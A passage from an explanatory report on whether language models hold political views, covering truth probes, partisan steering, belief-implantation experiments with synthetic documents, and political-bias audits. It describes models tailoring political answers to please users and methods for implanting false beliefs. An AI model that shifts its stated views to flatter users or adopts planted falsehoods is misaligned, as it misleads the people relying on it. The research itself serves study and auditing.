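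*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports that, in experiments of this kind, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found that models accommodate conservative users more than liberal ones when the prompt states the user's identity. This may be because models already assume the user is liberal, so stating it adds no information. The asymmetry could also be a ceiling effect, because a model that sides with Democrats on 75% of questions can move at most 25 percentage points further left but up to 75 to the right. Testers could reduce this problem by using questions on which the model is evenly split when it is told nothing about the user.

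A tester can separate the effects of reasons and identity by varying them independently. The table gives the expected results for a model that favours abolishing inheritance tax, if only one of three things drives its answers.

| Text before the question | Responds to reasons | Agrees with the user | Follows the surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong argument for keeping the tax, from an unnamed source | Moves towards keeping it | No change | Moves towards keeping it |
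| A slanted passage for keeping it that gives no reasons | No change | No change | Moves towards keeping it |
| The user says that they want to keep it, without giving reasons | No change | Moves towards keeping it | May move towards keeping it |
| The user wants to abolish it but asks about a strong argument for keeping it | Moves towards keeping it | No change | Depends on which side fills more of the text |
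| An unrelated text of the same length | No change | No change | No change |

Real models will probably show a mixture of these patterns, in which case a tester can report how much of each shift came from the argument and how much from the user's identity. If identity alone reverses the answers, the tester should also give the model a task that isn't for that user, such as drafting a neutral briefing for a parliamentary committee. If the model returns to its earlier side in the briefing, it may have a view that it sets aside to please the user. If it still writes what the last user wanted, there is little sign that it holds a view beyond that conversation. The same comparison matters for products that store notes about their users. "Auditing political and moral stance" covers a field audit of such personalised answers by Princeton researchers.

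## Looking for the view inside the network

A model that tells each user what they want to hear might still have a stable internal state that favours abolishing inheritance tax. Representationalists, who hold that a belief is a state inside the believer, would count that state as a belief if it played the right role. Researchers can look for such states in open-weight models like Llama, Qwen and Gemma, because anyone who runs these models can record their internal computations. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

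### How a probe works

As a model processes a text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that receives only these numbers and predicts some property of the text from them. To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and record the activations at its last token in one layer. They then fit a formula such as

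p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction. The further a statement's activations lie along it, the more likely the statement is to be true according to the probe.

A probe has thousands of weights, so it can separate true from false statements in almost any small training set. Researchers therefore test it on statements they left out of training, ideally on new topics and in new forms. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

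Some early probes failed these tests. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy for probes trained on statements like "Penguins can fly", but their data contained no negations. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added some. As they recount in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included other negated sentences.

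Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without truth labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, pairs each question with the answer "Yes" and with the answer "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the answer word itself no longer separates the two groups. A probe then gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

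L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since a probe could otherwise make the first term zero by always giving 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. The probe's accuracy also varied about half as much as that of the models' answers between differently worded prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's didn't fall.

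The method is weak because many properties other than truth belong to exactly one of two opposite answers. For example, "most Westerners believe this" would fit nearly as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method removes the most conspicuous difference between the two versions and relies on the assumption that the next most conspicuous one is knowledge. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, performed poorly on negations.

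Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the method also doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. That isn't possible for a probe trained only on questions about inheritance tax, because there would be no correct answers to measure accuracy against. The probe might show that a model sharply distinguishes "abolish" from "keep" without showing which one the model favours.

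### Negation, rewording and context

Later probes handle negation much better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that success depends more on the model than on the type of probe. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* reports that another group found two directions in the activations, one for truth in general and one that also depends on whether a statement is negated.

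*Represented but misread* (2026) shows how far a probe and a model's answers can differ. Its probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements about cities and countries, but the answers of two base models reflected this difference poorly. OLMo 2's answers placed true statements only 0.80 standard deviations above false ones. For Apertus the figure was −0.88, which means that it tended to rate the false statements as true. Fine-tuning corrected both models' answers, while the probes remained perfect throughout.

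The same study trained another probe on simple statements only, and this probe got the negated ones backwards. It seems to have detected whether the city and the country belong together. Two probes can therefore give opposite readings of the same model, depending on the statements used to train them.

Results conflict on whether probes still work after rewording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports honesty probes with an AUC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original form and between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded ones. Swapping a few words lowered the AUC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. But in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers kept an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. That rewording was much milder, because it only added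 openings such as "Simply put" to the same answer.

Probe readings may depend on how familiar the wording is to the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negation had no effect on its truth probes, but they generally became less accurate as the wording became less predictable to the model. Accuracy fell much more steeply for Llama 3.1 70B than for the smaller Gemma 3 4B, so a larger model doesn't guarantee a steadier reading. A tester who gets different readings for two wordings of the inheritance tax question should therefore check whether the same probe is stable when settled facts are reworded to a similar degree.

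Earlier conversation can reverse a probe's reading. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B using questions with no conversation before them. When a user then declared it "opposite day" and the conversation included a few deliberately wrong answers, the probe labelled true answers as false and false ones as true. An ethics probe also flipped. They suspected that the first probe had detected which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new probe that also worked on opposite day.

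The new probe's readings also flipped, but only on some topics. In one scripted conversation, the model appears to describe the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the probe classified the factual answers to questions about chakras as false, and Gemma got all of those questions wrong, up from 22% at the start. The readings for basic science stayed roughly the same, so the probe hadn't just stopped working. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect.

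### Four conditions for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein, like Davidson, would start with obvious matters such as the weather, not with monetary policy. They exclude disputed claims, such as "humans have free will", from accuracy tests. A researcher can therefore test a probe's accuracy on how much revenue inheritance tax raises, but not on whether the state should abolish the tax.

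A probe's readings are coherent if they obey the same logical rules as rates of agreement, so that the readings for a statement and its negation add up to about 1. Researchers can check this without knowing the right answer. But a probe that tracked what most economists think could produce much the same pattern.

Uniformity means that one method of reading the state works across subjects. If a probe trained on geography also works on biology and arithmetic, there is some reason to trust it on medicine. Applying it to moral and political claims is a bigger step, which researchers could make smaller by testing the probe on moral claims that almost everyone accepts, such as that cruelty for fun is wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement, because people could do little with a belief if they had to look for it in a different place for every sentence.

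Use means that the model relies on the state when it produces text. Researchers test this by altering the state and checking whether the output changes as it would if a belief had changed. Making the reading for abolition more positive should affect the essays and budgets a model writes, as well as how often it says "agree". Herrmann and Levinstein warn that use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because what a believer does also depends on its goals. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one could rely on the same belief and write opposite things.

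### What a probe may read instead of belief

Without a truth label, it is hard to tell a belief from other things that go along with truth on factual questions, such as what people commonly say. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied statements that were once widely believed but are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, these statements scored about 0.38 in Llama 3.3 70B, well above ordinary falsehoods, and 0.43 after the model was fine-tuned to play historical characters. One possible explanation is that the probe partly measures how often people have asserted something. The researchers acknowledge that it may track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

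A probe may also just predict the answer that the model is about to give, in which case we learn nothing from it that we couldn't learn by asking the question. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that its truth probes matched the models' own answers more closely than the correct labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes for Llama 3.1 scored 0.94 against the model's answers and 0.86 against the correct labels. For Gemma 2, the scores were 0.90 and 0.72.

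Finally, the reading may reflect a persona the model is playing. This fits the switch in readings that Lampinen and colleagues saw when Gemma argued both sides. Sturgeon and colleagues found that playing a historical character changed Llama's readings much less. Even so, the probe's readings were closer to "true" for falsehoods the character would have believed than for ones the character would have rejected.

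The table suggests a check for each possibility, and for one more that matters in politics.

| What the reading may track | A check for inheritance tax |
|---|---|
| What people commonly say | Test the probe on popular falsehoods and little-known truths |
| The answer the model is about to give | Tell the model to argue the opposite side, and see whether the reading flips |
| The persona's opinion | Compare the default assistant with a socialist and a libertarian character |
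| The political style of the wording | Put the case for abolition in left-wing and in right-wing language |

Researchers could also supply the missing labels, for example by labeling as true the claims that most ethicists accept. They should then check how much their results depend on that choice. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to do this, which is to relabel some statements that are neither true nor false as true and count how many true statements are then no longer classified as true.

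### Political directions and steering

Researchers can label texts by the author's party, though nobody can label political claims as true or false. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. A probe in layer 18 of 32 distinguished Republicans from Democrats with an AUC of 0.945. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right for 64.4% of tweets. The two figures measure different things, partly because many tweets have no political content, but the model's activations seem to contain more information about partisanship than its answers do.

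This is evidence that a model knows about politics, not that it holds a political view. A historian can recognise a Republican speech without agreeing with it. The political structure inside a model can also depend on its instructions. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) told models to adopt liberal or conservative perspectives and compared how they represented the 10,000 most common English words. The representations changed with the perspective, and the ones typical of each perspective formed in the second half of the network.

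Researchers test whether such a direction affects answers by steering the model, which means adding the direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Tam did this with 150 unfinished sentences on contested issues. When steered to the left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective", and when steered to the right, that it would be "a nightmare for taxpayers". On other prompts only the style changed. Both completions about repealing Obamacare opposed it, but one cited a Democratic senator and the other cited medical associations. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) steered a version of Llama 3.1 8B by altering a quarter of its attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. This moved the model's average position on the political compass in the intended direction across 11 paraphrased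 prompts.

Steering may make a direction do more than it does in normal operation. The steering pushes in *The Amplifying Mirror* were 15% to 30% of the total size of the activations, and they also made the model attribute invented statements to real politicians. Removing the direction is a better test of whether it causes an existing leaning. When Tam removed it, a sentence about Bernie Sanders became neutral, but Medicare for All was described as "a step back for patient care" and the sentence about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or may reappear in later layers.

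A second study, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), compared the same model with its base version on 84 unfinished sentences. The base model often took a side. The post-trained model wrote balanced overviews, yet the partisan probe placed nearly all of its activations on the Republican side. Tam traced about two-thirds of this offset to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet, and much of the rest to a feature that responds to numbered lists and formal prose. Republicans had written 18 of the 20 tweets that activated this feature most. The probe was therefore partly detecting format rather than party, and a tester who trusted its score would have inferred a conservative leaning that wasn't in the text.

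Tam then steered both versions along two narrower features, one for attacks on Joe Biden and one for progressive advocacy. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when steered along the first and a moral imperative when steered along the second. The post-trained model described them neutrally both times. Tam concludes that post-training leaves partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to what the model writes. "Cuts" is too strong, because steering the same post-trained model along the whole partisan direction reversed its stances in *The Amplifying Mirror*. The evidence fits the weaker claim that post-training stops the structure from affecting answers under ordinary conditions.

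### When the reading is steady and when it isn't

Suppose a probe shows the same leaning towards abolition in every conversation, although the model favours abolition in only 70% of its answers. If altering the internal state the probe measures shifts the model's answers, essays and budgets in the expected direction, a good explanation is that the model holds a firm view but reports it unreliably. If altering the state changes nothing, it may only encode the fact that abolition is a popular proposal. An interpretationist could not then use it to predict behaviour, and a representationalist would say that it lacks the function of a belief. So neither has reason to accept a steady probe reading alone as enough to show that the model holds a view.

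A reading could also be steady because it responds only to the topic. A belief should change given good evidence, so the tester should give the model a strong argument and see whether the reading changes. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* adds that the state might be acceptance instead of belief. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. An ordinary probe would probably detect both, so researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and observe what the model does.

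If a probe's reading varies, its interpretation depends on what it varies with. A reading that follows the model's sampled reasoning suggests that separate views form in separate conversations. One that follows the assigned character suggests that the persona holds the view. If the reading changes with the order of the answer options, while the same probe gives stable readings on factual questions, there is little reason to attribute a view to anything.

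Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals they found as role-play, not as changes of belief. They also found that steering along one direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The direction's meaning may instead be what changes, so a reversed reading does not necessarily indicate a reversed state. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs have to be over a conversation.

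### Implanting a belief

Researchers who train a belief into a model know what it is supposed to believe, so they have a label even where there is no agreed truth. They can then check which answers change beyond those they trained. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they either fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text mixed with 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, or wrote the most convincing system prompt they could. They also tried editing the network directly, which worked poorly.

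Both the documents and the prompts affected how the models did tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. But when another model argued against the claim over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the model trained on documents usually defended it. Training worked less well for obvious falsehoods. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Like Schwitzgebel's Geraldine, the model had some of a believer's dispositions but not others.

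An ordinary truth probe did not detect the difference between the two methods. It mostly classified the false claims as true and the real facts as false, whether the claims came from documents or from a prompt. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. These probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones from the documents. Identifying a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it. The invented documents contained unusually many expressions of surprise, and the probes may have detected the effect of those on the network.

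In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever fact appeared in a special tag in its prompt. The original model often went along with such a fact but nearly always named the prompt as its source, so the researchers counted only answers that used the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about facts outside the training data, the rate of such answers rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When users expressed doubt, these beliefs still gave way more often than beliefs trained in one by one.

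Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations from the middle layers into the words they pointed to, and measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. When the tag contained a false fact, these words were prominent in the original model but not in the trained one. Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probe had classified prompted claims as true, so the two internal measures give conflicting results for prompting, though they come from different models and prompts. Sutradhar and Roger later rewarded the model for not citing the prompt. They warn that this makes their behavioural results harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to leave out the source.

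Internal and behavioural measures can also rank methods differently. Sturgeon and colleagues challenged Llama 3.3 70B on false claims after three kinds of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | Shift in truth reading | Defended the claim | Used the claim in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers by a historical character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Training on a character's principles and self-descriptions | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
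| Narrow training that makes a model broadly malicious | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The malicious model had different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But training on principles made the model defend its claims about as often as the malicious model did, while shifting the probe's reading less than half as much. A tester who relied on the probe alone would have underestimated the effect of that training.

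These experiments concern facts, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not test beliefs about what ought to be. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, because they implanted beliefs about the self, such as being incapable or worthy. They fine-tuned ten models on sets of about 343 short reactions to everyday events. Each set reflected one of six beliefs but rarely named it. They then gave the models a questionnaire with six replies per item, one for each belief. On kinds of question the training had not covered, such as how to explain an event or what to do about it, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17%. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce this shift.

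The effect extended to unrelated tasks. Models trained on reactions that follow from believing oneself incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on reactions that follow from the opposite belief, on questions that both answered correctly when they had to choose. Wu and colleagues also estimated a direction from the questions that resembled the training data and added it to models without this training. In the best cases this reproduced 30% to 60% of the shift on the other questions, which is evidence that models use the direction, in this case for a belief that has no agreed truth label.

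Giving the belief in a prompt worked nearly as well as training. The best prompts shifted the questionnaire answers by 7 to 21 percentage points, compared with 14 to 24 for training, and reproduced 14 of 16 effects on behaviour. But the prompted models may mostly have chosen replies that resembled the prompt. Once the researchers controlled for similarity in meaning, the prompt's specific effect almost disappeared, whereas the effect of training remained. They did not test long conversations or contrary evidence, where prompted facts had failed in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

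The same approach could provide labels for political views. Researchers could train some copies of a model on texts that favour rent control, school uniforms or a wealth tax, and other copies on texts that oppose them. They could then build a probe that identifies which side each copy was trained to take, and check it on copies with implanted views about inheritance tax before applying it to the original model. A clear reading from the original model would still need a test of use, because a view acquired in ordinary training may look different inside the network from one that researchers implant.

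## Auditing political and moral stance

Outsiders can't probe the networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so their audits of these products rely on what the models write. The results can look contradictory. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced of six models in one recent test and the least neutral of five in another. One reason is that auditors look for different things, such as equal help for both sides, the absence of personal opinions or the presence of both sides' arguments. A model could do well on any of these measures and still hold a view.

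### What the audits count

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model treats opposing political perspectives equally. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair makes similar requests from opposing perspectives, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded every pair for even-handedness, meaning that both responses engage with the request in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Anthropic separately measured how often models refused and how often they acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

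OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The model GPT-5 thinking scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five axes of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without a valid reason. Charged liberal questions affected the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones.

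OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 is political, the estimate is compatible with bias in up to 1% of political responses.

In June 2026, the Washington Post published "Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them". It counted which side's arguments appeared in six models' answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for two sides, so a one-sided answer may show only which argument a model puts first. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of only 30 questions. If the set was that small, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 differed by one answer.

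The company Vetto tested models' neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, with another model playing the user. It ran each of 54 scenarios three times per model, and a panel of four models judged the results against 11 rubrics.

| Audit | What the score means | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Even-handedness across opposing requests | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 Maverick 66% |
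| OpenAI | Bias from 0 to 1, lower is better | o3 0.138, GPT-4o 0.107, GPT-5 models about 30% below earlier ones |
| Washington Post | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 80%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 70%, Gab's Arya 50%, Claude Opus 4.8 43%, Grok 4.3 40%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 7% |
| Vetto | Pass rate in a single run | Grok 4.3 72%, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, Claude Fable 5 55%, GPT-5.5 34%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 30% |

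Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in the Post's test of short answers and worst in Vetto's long conversations. It may present both sides at first and then give in to a persistent user, as many assistants did in the Brazilian study by Nogueira and colleagues. Gemini's pass rate was 30% for one run and 39% when a pass in any of three runs counted. Independent runs would have raised the second figure to about 66%, so Gemini mostly failed in the same places each time.

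Small differences between models in an audit may come from the test set-up. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

### Equal treatment and a firm stance

A model can write equally good essays for and against inheritance tax and still recommend abolishing it whenever someone asks for its opinion, just as a debate coach can prepare both teams equally well and still have a firm opinion on the motion. The table shows how three imaginary assistants would fare.

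| Assistant's habit | Anthropic's pairs | OpenAI's axes | The Post's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps both sides equally, but says "abolish it" when asked for an opinion | High score on essays | Penalty for personal opinions | One-sided, if it argues only for abolition |
| Explains both sides, but writes weaker essays for keeping the tax | Low score on essays | Little penalty, if the prompts are questions | Balanced |
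| Declines every political request | Low score and a high refusal rate | Penalty for refusing | No arguments to count |

A model that doesn't state opinions may still have them, since its developers may have trained it to withhold them. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude on a set of character traits. One is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Another describes Claude as generally happy to offer opinions, but not on subjects such as abortion and gun control.

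Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in the US midterm elections. The prompt demanded one name and told the models not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts for 479 races, with three answers per race from each model. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that named a major-party candidate (97%), and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%).

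These percentages exclude refusals. GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times. As a share of all 1,437 answers, GPT chose the Democrat 75% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 66% of the time. Both leanings are still strong, and neither model was simply choosing the party favoured in each district. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

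It is less clear whether the leanings belong to the models themselves. Both models could search the web, and Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers. When Convovo switched off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused to answer all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because the follow-up made both changes at once, it does not show how much of Grok's leaning came from the pages it found. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the original question, and OpenAI objected that the test does not reflect what ChatGPT's users see.

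Earlier models from the same two companies, GPT-5 and Grok 4, had scored 89% and 96% for even-handedness. The two results are compatible because Convovo tested which side the models would pick, whereas Anthropic tested how well they would help each side. They don't prove that one model can both pick a side and help each side equally well, because the versions differ.

### How far to trust the graders

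Anthropic, OpenAI and Vetto all use language models to judge political content. Anthropic had other models regrade part of its data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on whether a pair was even-handed 94% of the time, and with GPT-5 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

Those figures sound better than they are, because most pairs pass. If two graders each pass 90% of pairs at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Agreement of 92% then corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of

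(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

which is moderate agreement beyond chance. Anthropic also found a correlation of 0.86 between the even-handedness scores that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave to the tested models. With so few models, one outlier such as Llama 4 can produce much of a correlation like that.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains some of the disagreements between the two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, which were largest for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one response merely remarked that the issue was complex or one side got a noticeably more persuasive text. The graders had the same instructions but seem to have weighed them differently, and collecting more grades would not show which was right.

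OpenAI used reference answers to check its grader while developing it, but does not report how often the grader agreed with people or with other models. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero for bias.

High agreement between graders can also hide a shared slant. If two graders both mistake the same 10% of neutral answers for left-leaning ones and never make the opposite mistake, they will agree perfectly, and a model that is always neutral will seem to lean left in a tenth of its answers. Auditors can check for this by swapping the parties and their policies in a sample of answers. A fair grader should rate each swapped answer as leaning equally far in the opposite direction.

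### A moral-stance audit

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested nine models on 24 disputed issues, several of them moral. The researchers asked each question in three wordings at a temperature of 0.9, drew one answer per wording and recorded the majority stance. They also marked every case in which at least one answer took the opposite side. A small language model labelled the stances, and Grok-3-mini checked the labels. People then checked 60 labels and found 58 correct.

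All nine models said in every wording that women should have the same rights as men. They also agreed every time that the kafala system, which ties migrant workers in Gulf countries to their employers, is abusive. When asked whether children should have the right to make the main decisions about themselves, seven models said no and two said yes, but five of the nine switched between yes and no when the wording changed. The researchers take these changes as a sign of weakly held positions.

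Because the model answered each wording only once, sampling noise could have produced the same changes. A model with an 80% chance of saying no to any wording will give the same answer to three wordings only 52% of the time. Grading errors can also look like a change of side. If 2 labels in 60 are wrong, about one in ten sets of three labels will contain an error. The question is also vague, since someone could reasonably want a 17-year-old to decide but not a 5-year-old.

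The study also tested whether stances held when the researchers gave the models an opposing argument or arguments for both sides, reversed the question or, for most issues, asked the question in other languages. The stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. In some of the other 98, an argument may have given the model a good reason to change its answer.

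Equal treatment would be a strange standard for the question about women's rights, because few people would want a model to present both sides as equally reasonable. Anyone who audits moral or political stance has to decide which questions are open. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which helped it look balanced. Many conservatives also oppose conquest, so giving only arguments against it is poor evidence of a left-wing bias.

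### A field audit with a noise baseline

Most of these tests used developer interfaces, without the memories that ChatGPT keeps about its users. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Princeton-based Center for Information Technology Policy, reports preliminary results from people's own accounts. Just before the US midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted each election question through a user's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

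Repeated answers show how often the model's ratings differ by chance. Suppose that without memory, 90% of its answers to a question are rated 0 and 10% are rated +1. Two such answers will get different ratings 18% of the time. If memory raises the share of +1 ratings to 30%, an answer with memory and one without will get different ratings 34% of the time. An auditor who had only one answer with memory and one without might attribute the whole 34% to memory. Comparing two answers without memory shows that 18% is due to chance, so memory adds 16 percentage points.

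The Princeton researchers found that an answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers towards the user's own party, whether Democratic or Republican, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

The first result alone doesn't prove that memory shifts answers in a particular direction, because answers with and without memory would also differ more if memory only made answers more erratic. Comparing the two answers given with memory on can test for this, since erratic answers would also differ more from each other. More erratic answers would not favour the user's own party, so the second result is better evidence of tailoring, although its statistical support is weaker (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001). Both results may understate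 personalisation, since ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

The judges found a clear recommendation of a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. GPT-6.1 Sol refused only 22% of Convovo's requests, but Convovo used the developer interface and insisted on a name. The claim that "ChatGPT tells people how to vote" would therefore be almost entirely wrong about the app under ordinary questioning.

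The details may still change. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes an earlier version of the findings, in which answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The version from nine days later reports no substantial differences in sources and attributes the slant to what the answers emphasise.

### Why averages mislead

An average shift of 0.1 points could mean that every answer moved slightly, or that one answer in 20 moved by two points. The two would affect people very differently. Averages close to zero are even less informative, as the example of four imaginary assistants on the same scale shows.

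| Ratings | Average | Average distance from zero | What users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | Neutral answers |
| −2 or +2 at random | 0 | 2 | A slanted answer that may reverse on the next try |
| −2 on half the topics, +2 on the rest | 0 | 2 | A firm side on every topic |
| −2 for Democrats, +2 for Republicans | 0 | 2 | Agreement with their own party |

The average distance from zero separates the neutral assistant from the others, but it doesn't distinguish the other three from each other. To distinguish those three, the auditor needs separate averages for each topic and each group of users, and repeated answers to the same input. The Princeton researchers avoided the problem in the last row by measuring movement towards each user's own side. If they had only averaged the raw ratings, shifts among Democrats and Republicans would have tended to cancel out.

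Only the assistant in the third row is a good candidate for having political views, because it takes the same side on a topic each time. The assistant that answers at random may have none, and the one that agrees with everybody may be responding only to who is asking. Averaging across judges can cause the same confusion. If one judge rates an answer −2 and another rates it +2, the average is 0, even though neither judge found the answer neutral.

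Percentages can hide just as much. A model that scores 95% on Anthropic's test fails about 68 of the 1,350 pairs. If the pairs are spread evenly over the topics, it could fail every pair on seven topics. The score also doesn't show which side got the better treatment. A model that favours each side in half of the failed pairs gets the same score as one that favours the left in all of them.

### What US federal rules ask of vendors

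The US government now makes political neutrality a condition of buying language models. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

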